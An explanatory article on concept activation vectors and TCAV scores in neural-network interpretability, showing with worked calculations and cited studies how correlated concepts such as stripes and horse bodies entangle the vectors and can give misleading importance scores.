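# Entanglement of correlated concepts in concept activation vectors

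## Concept activation vectors and the score built on them

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the internal activations of a neural network that stands for a property people can name, such as "striped". Analysts use CAVs to find out what a trained model bases its outputs on. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The analyst collects striped pictures, finds the direction they have in common inside the network, and checks whether the "zebra" output rises along it. But most of the available striped pictures also show a horse-shaped animal, so the direction may stand partly for the animal's shape, and a high score for "striped" may actually be due to that shape.

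### From pictures to a vector

A neural network processes a picture in stages called layers. At each layer every artificial neuron outputs a number, its activation. Write the activations of one layer in a fixed order and they form a vector, so each picture becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. The individual coordinates need not match anything a person could name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed to describe this space through examples instead. Their procedure runs as follows:

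1. Choose a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and label in an input, and collect pictures that show it.
2. Collect a negative set of pictures without the concept. Random photographs are the usual choice.
3. Run all the pictures through the trained network, leaving its weights alone, and record the activations at one layer.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. It finds a flat boundary between them.
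5. Take the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the side where the concept pictures lie. This vector is the CAV.

The pictures from steps 1 and 2 make up the example set, which papers often call the probe dataset. The set can be small, and its pictures need not come from the model's training data. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

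The choice of pictures is the only part of the procedure that determines what the vector means. The linear classifier receives two sets of activations and finds a direction that separates them. If the striped set is full of zebras and the random set has few animals, body shape also separates the sets, and the vector can encode it along with stripes.

A classifier vector is made from the weights of a linear classifier and points in the direction along which the two groups are easiest to separate. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can differ from the direction of the concept, because the weights also adjust to unrelated variation in the activations. A mean-difference vector is computed without a classifier, by subtracting the average activation of the pictures without the concept from the average activation of those with it.

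### From a vector to a score

A vector for "striped" leaves open whether the zebra output depends on stripes. To get at that, Kim and colleagues used the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes when the activations move slightly along the vector. Let a(x) be the activations of picture x at the chosen layer, h the function by which the rest of the network turns those activations into its output for "zebra", and v the CAV. Then

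S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + ε·v) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the output changes with each activation. Its dot product with v (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) gives the rate of change along v. If S(x) is positive, a small step in the "striped" direction raises the network's output for "zebra" on that picture.

One such number belongs to one picture. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, sums up a whole class:

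TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) gives the usual interpretation of the score. A score near 1 means the concept pushes the output towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes the output away from the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The score is the fraction of pictures with a positive directional derivative, so it ignores how large the derivatives are. If four zebra pictures have derivatives of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and −3, the score is 0.75, although the average is clearly negative. Derivatives of 5, 8, 6 and −0.01 also give 0.75. A direction to which the model barely responds can therefore score as high as one to which it responds strongly. Kim and colleagues noted that one could instead use a measure that accounts for magnitude.

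Counting signs also makes the TCAV score unstable when effects are weak. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that a CAV converges as the number of random pictures N grows, with a variance that shrinks roughly as 1/N, but the score may not converge with it. When the true derivative is close to zero, a small change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign, and an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard count with a smooth curve on which a derivative near zero counts as about one half. This makes the score more stable but doesn't change the vector's direction, so it doesn't help if the vector represents something other than the intended concept.

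Even a random set of images yields a vector, so analysts check a concept's scores in one of two ways. They compare the scores with those of vectors trained on random images, or they repeat the estimate with many random negative sets and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In Kim and colleagues' zebra analysis, a test of the second kind rejected a high-scoring vector for "dotted". Such a test would probably not reject a vector that captures stripes and horse bodies together in every run, because the vector's scores would be consistent.

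There is decent evidence that the method can work. On two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found high scores for "red" in the class "fire engine" and for "striped" in the class "zebra". In a controlled experiment, they also trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that depended on the caption would lose accuracy. All four networks used the picture more than the caption for cabs, but the balance varied between networks for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

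In that experiment, Kim and colleagues built the caption vectors from images in which they had randomly shuffled every pixel outside the caption, so the shape of a cab could not contribute to the vector for the word "cab". The same method cannot separate stripes from zebras in ordinary photographs, because shuffling the animal's pixels would also destroy its stripes.

### Entanglement

A vector labelled with one concept is entangled with a second concept when it also responds to that second concept. Kim and colleagues had already noticed that the vectors of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. They regarded this as natural and even useful. They also trained "relative" CAVs, which use the competing concepts as the negative set, to bring out fine differences between related concepts.

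Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, treated it as a source of error. Their point is that an analyst names a vector after its example set and then assumes that the name is a full description, when a vector called "striped" may encode "striped" and "red" at once. A TCAV score for stripes then takes in the effect of redness without anyone noticing. Their formal definition, put in terms of the zebra case, makes the "striped" vector v entangled with "horse-shaped body" if

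a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

for every activation a⁺ from a picture with such a body and every activation a⁻ from a picture without one.

"Every" is a strict requirement. Nicolson and colleagues note that the linear classifiers behind CAVs typically reach only 80 to 95% accuracy on their own concept, so they will rarely separate a different concept perfectly. In practice, entanglement is a matter of degree, measured by how much higher the vector scores pictures with a horse-shaped body on average. This comparison has to hold stripes fixed. If the horse pictures are mostly zebras, a vector that responds only to stripes will also score them higher. A fair test compares plain horses with plain objects, and zebras with striped shirts.

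High accuracy on the concept itself does not rule entanglement out. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument, which carries over directly. Let one score equal 1 for striped pictures and 0 for the rest. Let another add 0.5 whenever a horse-shaped body is present:

| Picture | Stripes only | Stripes + 0.5 × body |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1.5 |
| Striped shirt | 1 | 1 |
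| Brown horse | 0 | 0.5 |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every striped picture above every plain one, so both seem to detect stripes perfectly. But only the entangled score changes when a horse replaces the teapot.

### Three places where the correlation can sit

"Stripes and horse bodies occur together" is a statement about some collection of pictures, and a CAV analysis involves three.

| Dataset | What it is for | What the correlation can do there |
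|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learned its weights from it | Lead the model to represent or use stripes and bodies together |
| Example set | The analyst estimates the CAV from it | Tilt the "striped" vector towards the body |
| Audit data | The analyst examines the trained model on it | Hide how the model behaves when stripes and bodies come apart |

One collection can fill two of these roles. Kim and colleagues drew the zebra pictures for their scores from labelled training examples. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, keep their audit data separate from the training data but also use the audit data to compute the concept vectors.

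The choice of examples also strongly affects a concept's vector, even when the model stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same scene classifier to estimate vectors for 32 concepts from each of two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. They compared each concept's two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. The average similarity was below 0.1, although the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well within each collection.

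Klein isolated the effect of correlation in text, using negative sentiment in Amazon reviews as the target concept and reading it from the activations of two language models. In natural reviews, first-person wording ("I", "my") is almost unrelated to sentiment, appearing in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. Klein then built example sets in which first-person wording matched negative sentiment 90% of the time. With vectors from those sets, adding or removing a first-person reference typically moved the sentiment score by 12 to 17% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. Negation, which is naturally more common in negative reviews, moved it by only 5 to 6% under the same artificial correlation. The entanglement here therefore came from the example set rather than from a natural association.

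Balancing the example set removed most of the systematic shift, but not in every case. In restaurant reviews, where the target concept was sentiment about service, changing only the sentiment about food still moved one model's "service" score by up to 28% of the gap. The service and food directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 in the activations. Some of the overlap seems to lie in the model's own representation, where choosing better examples for the vector cannot remove it.

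Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope lens artifact, then audited it on collections in which they had pasted the lens into more and more of the melanoma images. This raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a linear probe (a classifier trained to read a concept off the activations) assigned to the lens also rose, to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts and classes. Two kinds of CAV score stayed high and drifted up and down. Rane and colleagues took the correct value in the last two layers to be zero because the lens was absent from the training images. This is an assumption, since a network can respond to objects absent from its training data. But the weights were the same in every audit, so such a response cannot explain why the scores changed from one collection to the next.

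### Reliance

A model relies on a concept if changing that concept alone in the input changes the model's output. For the zebra classifier, this means repainting the coat, leaving the animal's shape and the background as they were, and watching the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* puts the same idea in the notation of causal inference, where do(M = m) means setting the property M to the value m by intervention. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) contains a proposition that a readout can recover M from a model's activations even though

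P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂))

for all values m₁ and m₂. All it takes is a classifier whose prediction depends on some other property, one that interventions on M leave untouched.

A CAV can therefore exist for a concept that the model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed the same thing for sentence properties. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A small neural classifier still recovered tense from the networks' sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was hardly better, at 80 to 83%, for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the networks started.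 When networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy was only 60 to 63%, even with ordinary training data. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains that the probing classifier learns separately from the model and may detect a mere correlation between activations and concept.

The directional derivative is meant to close this gap. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the linear classifier's accuracy shows whether the network encodes a concept, and the derivative shows whether the network uses it. But the derivative measures the effect of a step in activation space, while reliance concerns the effect of a change in the image. The two agree only to the extent that repainting the coat would move the activations along v. If v is entangled, a step along it moves the activations toward "horse" as well as "stripes", and the zebra output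 may rise because of "horse". Determining which concept was responsible requires a test that changes the input itself.

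## How co-occurring concepts come to share a direction

A short calculation shows how far a "striped" vector leans towards the horse-shaped body. Suppose that stripes always add the same vector u1 to a layer's activations, and that a horse-shaped body always adds another vector u2:

activation = c1·u1 + c2·u2 + noise

Here c1 is 1 for a striped picture and 0 for any other, and c2 does the same for the body. The noise is everything else in the picture and is unrelated to both concepts. Real networks are messier, but Zhou and Gerych (2026) note in *ConceptBasis* that many experimental results fit the idea that concepts occupy roughly linear directions. The simple rule is useful because we know in advance that the vector for "striped" should be u1.

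### Subtracting averages

For the mean-difference vector, start with the striped pictures. Their average activation is u1 plus u2 times the share of them that show a body. Among the others, it is just u2 times their share. The noise averages out, and subtraction leaves

v1 = u1 + [P(c2 | c1) − P(c2 | not c1)]·u2

The term in brackets is the error. It is zero only if bodies are equally common in striped and plain pictures.

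Take an example set of 100 pictures in which the labels for stripes and bodies correlate at 0.6:

| | Horse-shaped body | No such body |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 40 (zebras) | 10 (striped shirts) |
| Not striped | 10 (brown horses) | 40 (teapots) |

Bodies appear in 80% of the striped pictures and 20% of the plain ones, so the bracket equals 0.6. Let u1 and u2 be perpendicular and of length 1, and write each vector as its coordinates along u1 and u2. The "striped" vector is then (1, 0.6). By the same reasoning the "horse-shaped body" vector is (0.6, 1). Their cosine similarity is

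(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1² + 0.6²) = 1.2 / 1.36 = 0.88

The model's own two directions are 90 degrees apart (a cosine of 0). Each estimated vector is rotated 31 degrees towards the other concept's direction, so the two estimated vectors are only 28 degrees apart.

Pahde and colleagues proved that regressing the activations on the concept's label alone gives the mean-difference vector. The vector therefore also includes the effects of whatever tends to occur with the concept, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Collecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because the formula for this bias doesn't include the sample size.

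Because both vectors lean, their cosine rises faster than the correlation. If each concept appears in half the pictures and the correlation is r, the cosine is 2r/(1 + r²):

| Correlation of the labels | Cosine of the two mean-difference vectors |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

When one concept is rarer than the other, their vectors contain unequal amounts of each other's direction. Suppose half the pictures show a horse, a tenth show a saddle, and every saddle is on a horse. The "saddle" vector then contains 0.56 of the horse direction, while the "horse" vector contains only 0.2 of the saddle direction. The vectors most at risk of entanglement are therefore those of rare concepts that nearly always appear with a common one.

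Two concepts can come to share a direction without either causing the other. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties appear together almost only in pictures of men. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction, and pushing an image generator along the "necktie" vector also produced facial hair such as moustaches.

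### Training a classifier

A classifier vector leans toward the correlated concept for a different reason. The simplest case is a linear classifier fitted by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the label. Without noise, the coordinate along u1 is exactly c1, so the classifier can predict stripes perfectly from that coordinate alone. Its weights are therefore (1, 0) and its vector is u1, even though the concepts are correlated in the example set.

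Now add independent noise with variance 0.25 to each coordinate, which is as much as the variance of each label. The least-squares weights are the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix times the covariance between the activations and the label:

w = [0.50, 0.15; 0.15, 0.50]⁻¹ · (0.25, 0.15) = (0.45, 0.16)

This is proportional to (1.64, 0.6). The classifier vector for the body has the same components swapped, (0.6, 1.64), and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.65.

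The vector leans toward the body direction because the stripe coordinate has become unreliable. Consider a picture whose stripe coordinate is 0.5, halfway between the values for "plain" and "striped". Judged by that coordinate alone, the picture is equally likely to be striped or plain. But if its body coordinate is 1, it probably shows a horse-shaped animal, and most such animals in this example set are zebras. With normally distributed noise, the chance of stripes rises to 73%. Over the whole set, using both coordinates raises the share of the label's variance that the classifier explains from 50% to 55%. A vector that used only the stripe coordinate would therefore make the classifier less accurate.

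The more noise there is, the more the classifier relies on the second clue:

| Noise variance | Classifier vector for "striped" | Cosine with the vector for the body |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.05 | (1, 0.14) | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0.37) | 0.65 |
| 1 | (1, 0.52) | 0.82 |
| very large | (1, 0.60) | 0.88 |

In the last row, the classifier vector has become the mean-difference vector. The classifier vector is never worse than the mean-difference vector in this example, which seems to contradict Pahde and colleagues, who recommend the mean difference. They measured the true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without a concept, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of skin. In all 13 convolutional layers of one image classifier, on three datasets, the mean-difference vector was closer to that direction than the classifier vector was.

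The two results concern different kinds of disturbance. Pahde and colleagues analysed random noise that pushes two coordinates up or down together. A classifier can cancel part of this noise by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. With shared noise of variance 1 along the diagonal and independent noise of variance 0.25 in each coordinate, the classifier vector is (1, −0.67), although the concept lies along (1, 0). The mean difference stays at (1, 0) because the noise averages out. But their proof of this assumes that the noise is independent of the concept's label, and in an example set made up mostly of zebras, a horse-shaped body is correlated with stripes. They leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. Their recommendation is sound for variation unrelated to the concept, but it does not prevent a correlated concept from affecting the vector.

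The clean result without noise also depends on least squares, but many analysts use a support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap (the margin) between the two groups. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that such a classifier can give weight to a second concept even when the first concept's coordinates separate the groups perfectly. This happens whenever the second concept also separates the few examples nearest the boundary.

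Four pictures illustrate this. The coordinates are centred, so striped pictures have a positive first coordinate and plain ones a negative first coordinate:

| Picture | Stripe coordinate | Body coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Faintly striped zebra | 0.5 | 1 |
| Boldly striped shirt | 2.5 | −1 |
| Teapot with a faint pattern | −0.5 | −1 |
| Plain brown horse | −2.5 | 1 |

The stripe coordinate alone classifies all four pictures correctly, but the zebra and the teapot lie only 0.5 from the boundary. With the diagonal direction (1, 1), all four lie 1.06 from the boundary. The widest-margin classifier therefore uses the diagonal, which weights the body as heavily as the stripes. The labels for stripes and bodies are uncorrelated across the four pictures, so an analyst who balanced the example set by counting labels would find no problem. The correlation exists only among the hard cases, where stripes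 are faint or nearly present.

### Overlap in the model itself

So far u1 and u2 have been perpendicular, and all the overlap has come from the example set. But a model trained on photographs where stripes and bodies go together may represent them with directions that point partly the same way. Zhou and Gerych call the first cause confounding and the second geometric overlap, which remains after the estimate has accounted for co-occurrence. In their image-text model, accounting for co-occurrence removed only about a third of the average overlap between directions.

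The causes can produce similar vectors. If u1 and u2 have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0, the mean-difference vectors come out as follows:

| Example set | Cosine when u1 and u2 are perpendicular | Cosine when u1 and u2 have a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and bodies uncorrelated | 0 | 0.50 |
| Correlated at 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Balancing the example set removes the entanglement in the left-hand column but leaves a cosine of 0.5 in the right-hand column. This isn't an estimation error, because the "striped" vector is now exactly u1, the change that stripes make to the activations. The vector is still entangled, since it gives higher values to pictures with a horse-shaped body, but that layer contains no purer estimate of what stripes add.

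Networks learn overlapping directions partly because they lack space. A layer with n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions, and a network may need to represent many more properties than that. Representing more properties than there are dimensions is called superposition. But lack of space alone doesn't require much overlap. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that the same layer can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions.

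Correlated data supply a further reason, according to Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. Each word i has a direction w_i in the compressed layer. Let f_i be 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The network rebuilds it as

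ReLU(‖w_i‖²·f_i + Σ(j≠i) (w_i·w_j)·f_j + b_i)

where b_i is a learned constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum in the middle is the interference from the other words in the passage. For unrelated words this is a nuisance, and the network does best to keep the dot products small. But if "Christmas" often occurs with "December", a positive dot product lets the presence of "December" help to rebuild "Christmas". Overlap is then an advantage. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network rebuilt the word better in its context than when it was the only word in the input.

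The overlap between learned directions depended on the pressure to compress. Prieto and colleagues found that words formed clusters by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, because overlapping directions can represent the words with smaller weights. In a simpler test with 12 artificial features, the learned directions became perpendicular once the layer also had 12 dimensions.

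These were small networks that rebuilt word lists, so they show that training can produce real overlap, but not how much of it a zebra classifier contains. In other toy experiments, reported in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), features that were correlated in pairs instead ended up perpendicular. The proposed explanation is that training separates features that are often active together because they would interfere most. The results probably differ because the data were structured differently. In Prieto and colleagues' analysis, overlap helps when a few broad patterns account for much of the variation, as topics and seasons do in text, and isolated pairs of features lack such patterns. A correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to suspect overlap in the model, but one still has to measure whether the overlap exists and how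 large it is.

Nicolson and colleagues trained image classifiers on three versions of a dataset of simple coloured shapes. In the first, colours and shapes combined freely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, only triangles could be red and all triangles were red. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors rose from each version to the next, until the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept. But the example pictures used to compute the vectors followed the same rules as the training pictures. In the third version, the examples of both concepts were pictures of red triangles, so the vectors had to coincide regardless of what the network had learned. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the training pictures from that of the example pictures.

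### Why exclusive concepts get opposed vectors

Some concepts never occur together. Each object in Nicolson and colleagues' pictures has exactly one colour, and the vectors for red, green and blue often had negative cosines with one another. A "red" vector therefore also stood for "not blue" and "not green". They think this happens because the model has encoded the fact that one colour rules out the others.

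The example set is enough to produce the same pattern. Their pictures of "red" contained only red objects, while the negative set consisted of random pictures with all three colours. Suppose the model represents the colours by three perpendicular directions of equal length, with no trace of opposition. If the colours are equally common in the random pictures, the mean-difference vectors are

v_red = u_red − (u_red + u_green + u_blue)/3 = (2·u_red − u_green − u_blue)/3

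v_blue = (2·u_blue − u_red − u_green)/3

The "red" and "blue" vectors have a cosine of −0.5. The negative set for "red" contains more blue than the "red" pictures do, so subtracting its average subtracts blue. With k equally common colours, the cosine is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two colours and −0.2 for six. This is the bracketed term from the first formula, which is negative here.

Changing the negative set can reverse the sign of the cosine between two concept vectors. Nicolson and colleagues also estimated vectors for features of skin lesions, such as regular and irregular blood-vessel patterns. These two patterns are opposites, so one would expect their vectors to point away from each other. But when the negative set for both consisted of lesions with no such pattern, the "regular" vector had a cosine of 0.11 with the "irregular" one and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept.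 Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the shared negative set was the cause, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. If "regular", "irregular" and "absent" have perpendicular directions of equal length, then u_regular − u_absent and u_irregular − u_absent have a cosine of +0.5, because both subtract u_absent.

The model itself may still represent concepts in opposed directions. In the test with 12 artificial features, Prieto and colleagues found that layers of 6 to 10 dimensions arranged the features in opposed pairs. When one feature in a pair is active, it pushes the other's value below zero, and the ReLU removes the interference. So a negative cosine between "red" and "blue" may come from how the network represents the colors, from the choice of negative pictures, or from both.

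### How strong a correlation does harm

The formulas show that any correlation, however small, tilts a mean-difference vector and, with noise, a classifier vector too. Experiments are needed to tell whether the tilt matters in practice. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation in steps and tested how well several methods still recovered each concept.

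Mueller and colleagues worked with two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and left their weights unchanged. They used grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then raised the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain by including more sentences that had both, using correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. At each level, they trained a separate linear classifier for every label on activations from the model's middle layer.

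They tested the classifiers on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. They calculated the correlation between each classifier's output and the true label, then averaged over the concepts. A classifier that had learned to rely on "science" to detect "positive" would do worse on these sentences, because the domain no longer gave information about sentiment.

The classifiers' results held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond that. Up to 0.9, they still did better than sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large set of mostly inactive features from activations without using labels. When Mueller and colleagues tied past tense to passive voice instead, the classifiers' results dropped sharply at 0.9 and above. Mueller and colleagues tested no level between 0.5 and 0.9, so serious damage could start anywhere in that range. With balanced labels,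 the 90% match in Klein's review sets is a correlation of 0.8, which is within that range, and it did noticeable harm.

At a correlation of 1, no method can separate two concepts from the examples alone, because no example shows one without the other. One type of autoencoder performed about as well at a correlation of 1 as at lower correlations, but it relies on an additional assumption. It learns from the differences between paired sentences, and the assumption is that only a few concepts change within each pair.

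These results do not establish 0.5 as a safe limit for concept vectors. The sentences came from a simple grammar, and the classifiers identified their own concepts almost perfectly when no correlations were added, so the activations contained little noise. In the two-concept example, low noise keeps a classifier vector close to u1. With photographs of faint stripes and half-hidden animals, concept vectors are likely to become entangled at lower correlations.

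The measure also reacts weakly to a tilt. In the two-concept example with noise variance 0.25 and the correlation lowered to 0.5, the output of a pure "striped" vector would correlate with the label at 0.71 on a balanced test set, and that of the tilted least-squares vector at 0.68. The difference would barely show on a graph, even though the least-squares vectors for the two concepts would already have a cosine of 0.53.

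Mueller and colleagues' other main experiment shows that a feature can track one concept but affect others when it is changed. They took the autoencoder feature that best tracked each concept, set it to five times its maximum value, and measured how the model's final layer changed. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on unrelated ones. For the most basic type of autoencoder on Pythia-70M, the average score was 0.29 when the correlation in the training sentences was 0.1, and 0.31 when it was 0.9. The sum covers seven to nine other labels, so a typical side effect was roughly two-fifths the size of the intended effect.

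Across the autoencoders and models, selectivity rose with the correlation in some cases and fell in others. The side effects were large even at a correlation of 0.1, so confounding in the training sentences cannot be their main cause. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so interaction between features doesn't explain the side effects either. Each feature affected several concepts by itself, through its own direction or through what the later layers did with it.

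## How overlap credits the wrong concept

A tilted vector gives a wrong explanation when an analyst computes a score from it. In the two-concept example, the "striped" vector came out as (1, 0.6), although stripes alone move the activations along (1, 0). Suppose the rest of the network outputs the body coordinate as its value for "zebra", so the gradient is (0, 1) for every picture. Repainting a coat changes only the stripe coordinate and leaves the output the same, so this model doesn't rely on stripes.

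### A perfect score for an unused concept

Scaled to length 1, the "striped" vector is (0.86, 0.51). Its directional derivative is

S(x) = (0, 1) · (0.86, 0.51) = 0.51

This holds for every zebra picture, so every derivative is positive and the TCAV score for "striped" is 1. The vector for the body, (0.51, 0.86), has a derivative of 0.86 and also scores 1. Both concepts get a perfect score, even though the output depends only on the body.

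A much smaller tilt would have done the same damage, because TCAV counts signs and discards sizes:

| Correlation in the example set | "Striped" vector | Derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (1, 0.6) | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1 |
| −0.1 | (1, −0.1) | −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.6 | (1, −0.6) | −0.51 | 0 |

In the last row, an analyst collected mostly striped shirts as examples and mostly brown horses as the negative set. Bodies are rarer among the striped pictures than among the plain ones, so the vector points away from the body. From the score of 0, this analyst would conclude that stripes count against "zebra", even though both analysts examined the same model.

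The score can also be wrong about a concept that the model does use. Suppose stripes lower the zebra output, with a gradient of (−0.5, 1). The derivative along the tilted vector is (−0.5 + 0.6)/1.17 = 0.09, so the score for stripes is again 1. In general, the sign is wrong whenever the body's contribution to the derivative opposes the concept's own contribution and is larger.

This doesn't depend on the model being linear. If the zebra output follows an S-shaped curve of the body coordinate, the derivative is 0.51 times the curve's slope. The slope varies from picture to picture but is always positive, so the score is still 1. Nicolson and colleagues skip layers with no non-linear step after them, because the gradient there is the same for every input and each vector scores exactly 0 or 1. That is sensible, but moving to an earlier layer doesn't remove a tilt.

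Significance tests don't catch the error either. In this model, about half of all random vectors score 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.5. The "striped" vector scores 1 nearly every time. If each run draws 50 new striped and 50 new plain pictures, and the noise variance is 0.25, this happens because the tilt of 0.6 is more than four standard deviations above zero.

Using more pictures can make the error more consistent and so harder to notice. With a correlation of only 0.05, 50 pictures of each kind give a positive tilt in about 64% of runs, so the scores vary between runs and the analyst has a reason to be suspicious. With 5,000 of each, practically every run gives a score of 1. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over several runs, which reduces its variance in proportion to the number of runs, but here the average converges on the wrong score.

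The false credit comes from the estimated vector, not from overlap inside the model alone. With a balanced example set, the "striped" vector is exactly the change that stripes make, even if the model's own directions overlap. A positive derivative along this vector means that adding a little more stripe to the coat would raise the zebra output. The score is right even if the network responds to stripes only because it represents them much as it represents bodies. The score goes wrong when the vector includes a component that adding stripes would not produce.

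Vectors trained on ordinary photographs probably contain much information about correlated concepts. *Probing the Probes* examined 148 kinds of object in a standard image classifier. For each object, say a horse, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 50 pictures with it and 50 without. They then collected pictures without horses that this classifier had mistaken for horses, and trained a second classifier to separate them from other pictures without horses. Although the second classifier was trained without any pictures of the object, it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing.

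The two classifiers' vectors had a mean cosine of 0.62. If a model's output depended only on what the second vector captures, the derivative along the ordinary "horse" vector would be 0.62 times the length of the gradient. With a gradient of length 1, as in the zebra example, that is 0.62, compared with 0.51 there. But this figure probably overstates the entanglement. The first classifier chose the second's pictures, so those pictures lie far along the first vector by construction. Also, a cow mistaken for a horse has four legs and a coat, which many people would count as part of what "horse" means.

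### Red triangles

In the zebra example, we know what the model uses because we defined the model ourselves. Nicolson and colleagues wanted similar knowledge about a trained network, so they built Elements, a generator of synthetic pictures. Each picture shows four objects. In the simple version, every object is a square, circle, triangle or plus sign, is red, green or blue, and is striped, spotted or solid. Size, brightness and position also vary. There are 69 classes, one for each combination of two or three properties, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted red squares". A picture belongs to every class that at least one of its objects fits.

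They trained a small convolutional network on each of the three versions from the previous section. In the second version, only triangles can be red, so it drops the 12 classes that require a red object of another shape but keeps green and blue triangles.

They estimated 30 vectors per concept, each with a different random negative set, and averaged the cosines over pairs of vectors with different negative sets. The similarity between "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first version, where colours and shapes combine freely. It was slightly positive in the second, and most of the rise came in the third. The negative cosines between mutually exclusive concepts were closer to zero in a larger version with six colours and five shapes, which fits the −1/(k − 1) rule from the previous section.

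The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on texture and shape. Concepts other than "stripes" and "triangle" should therefore score low or fail the significance test. In the first version, only those two concepts scored high across several layers. In the second version, "red" also scored high, although its cosine with "triangle" was small. This is expected from the zebra calculation, since a slight positive tilt is enough to produce a high score.

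Such a tilt could come from the example set. Each picture in the "red" set contains four red objects, with shapes that occur in that version of the data. In the second version, all four must be triangles. The random pictures in the negative set contain other shapes too, so the two sets differ in "triangle" as well as "red".

Nicolson and colleagues also compared dot products. In the second and third versions, the "triangle" vectors gave higher values for the "red" pictures than for random ones, which they took as evidence of entanglement. But the red pictures contain many triangles, so a vector that responded only to triangles would also give them higher values. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the "triangle" vector responds to colour.

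### Does perfect accuracy rule out red?

The high score for "red" is misleading only if the network doesn't use red. Of 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of them correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude from this accuracy that the network is unlikely to use red for this class.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the accuracy. In this version every red object is a triangle, so red is perfectly reliable evidence of a triangle, and a network could use it without ever making a mistake. Compare two rules for striped objects. One gives a point for a triangular shape. The other gives a point for a triangular shape and another for red. Both answer "striped triangle" if the total is at least 1:

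| Striped object | Shape only | Shape plus red | Occurs in the second version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue triangle | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Red square | 0 | 1 | No |

The rules give different answers only for the red square, which the test set can't contain. Both would classify all 2,374 pictures correctly, and the other 2,626 as well. Testing on more pictures from the same generator wouldn't distinguish the two rules.

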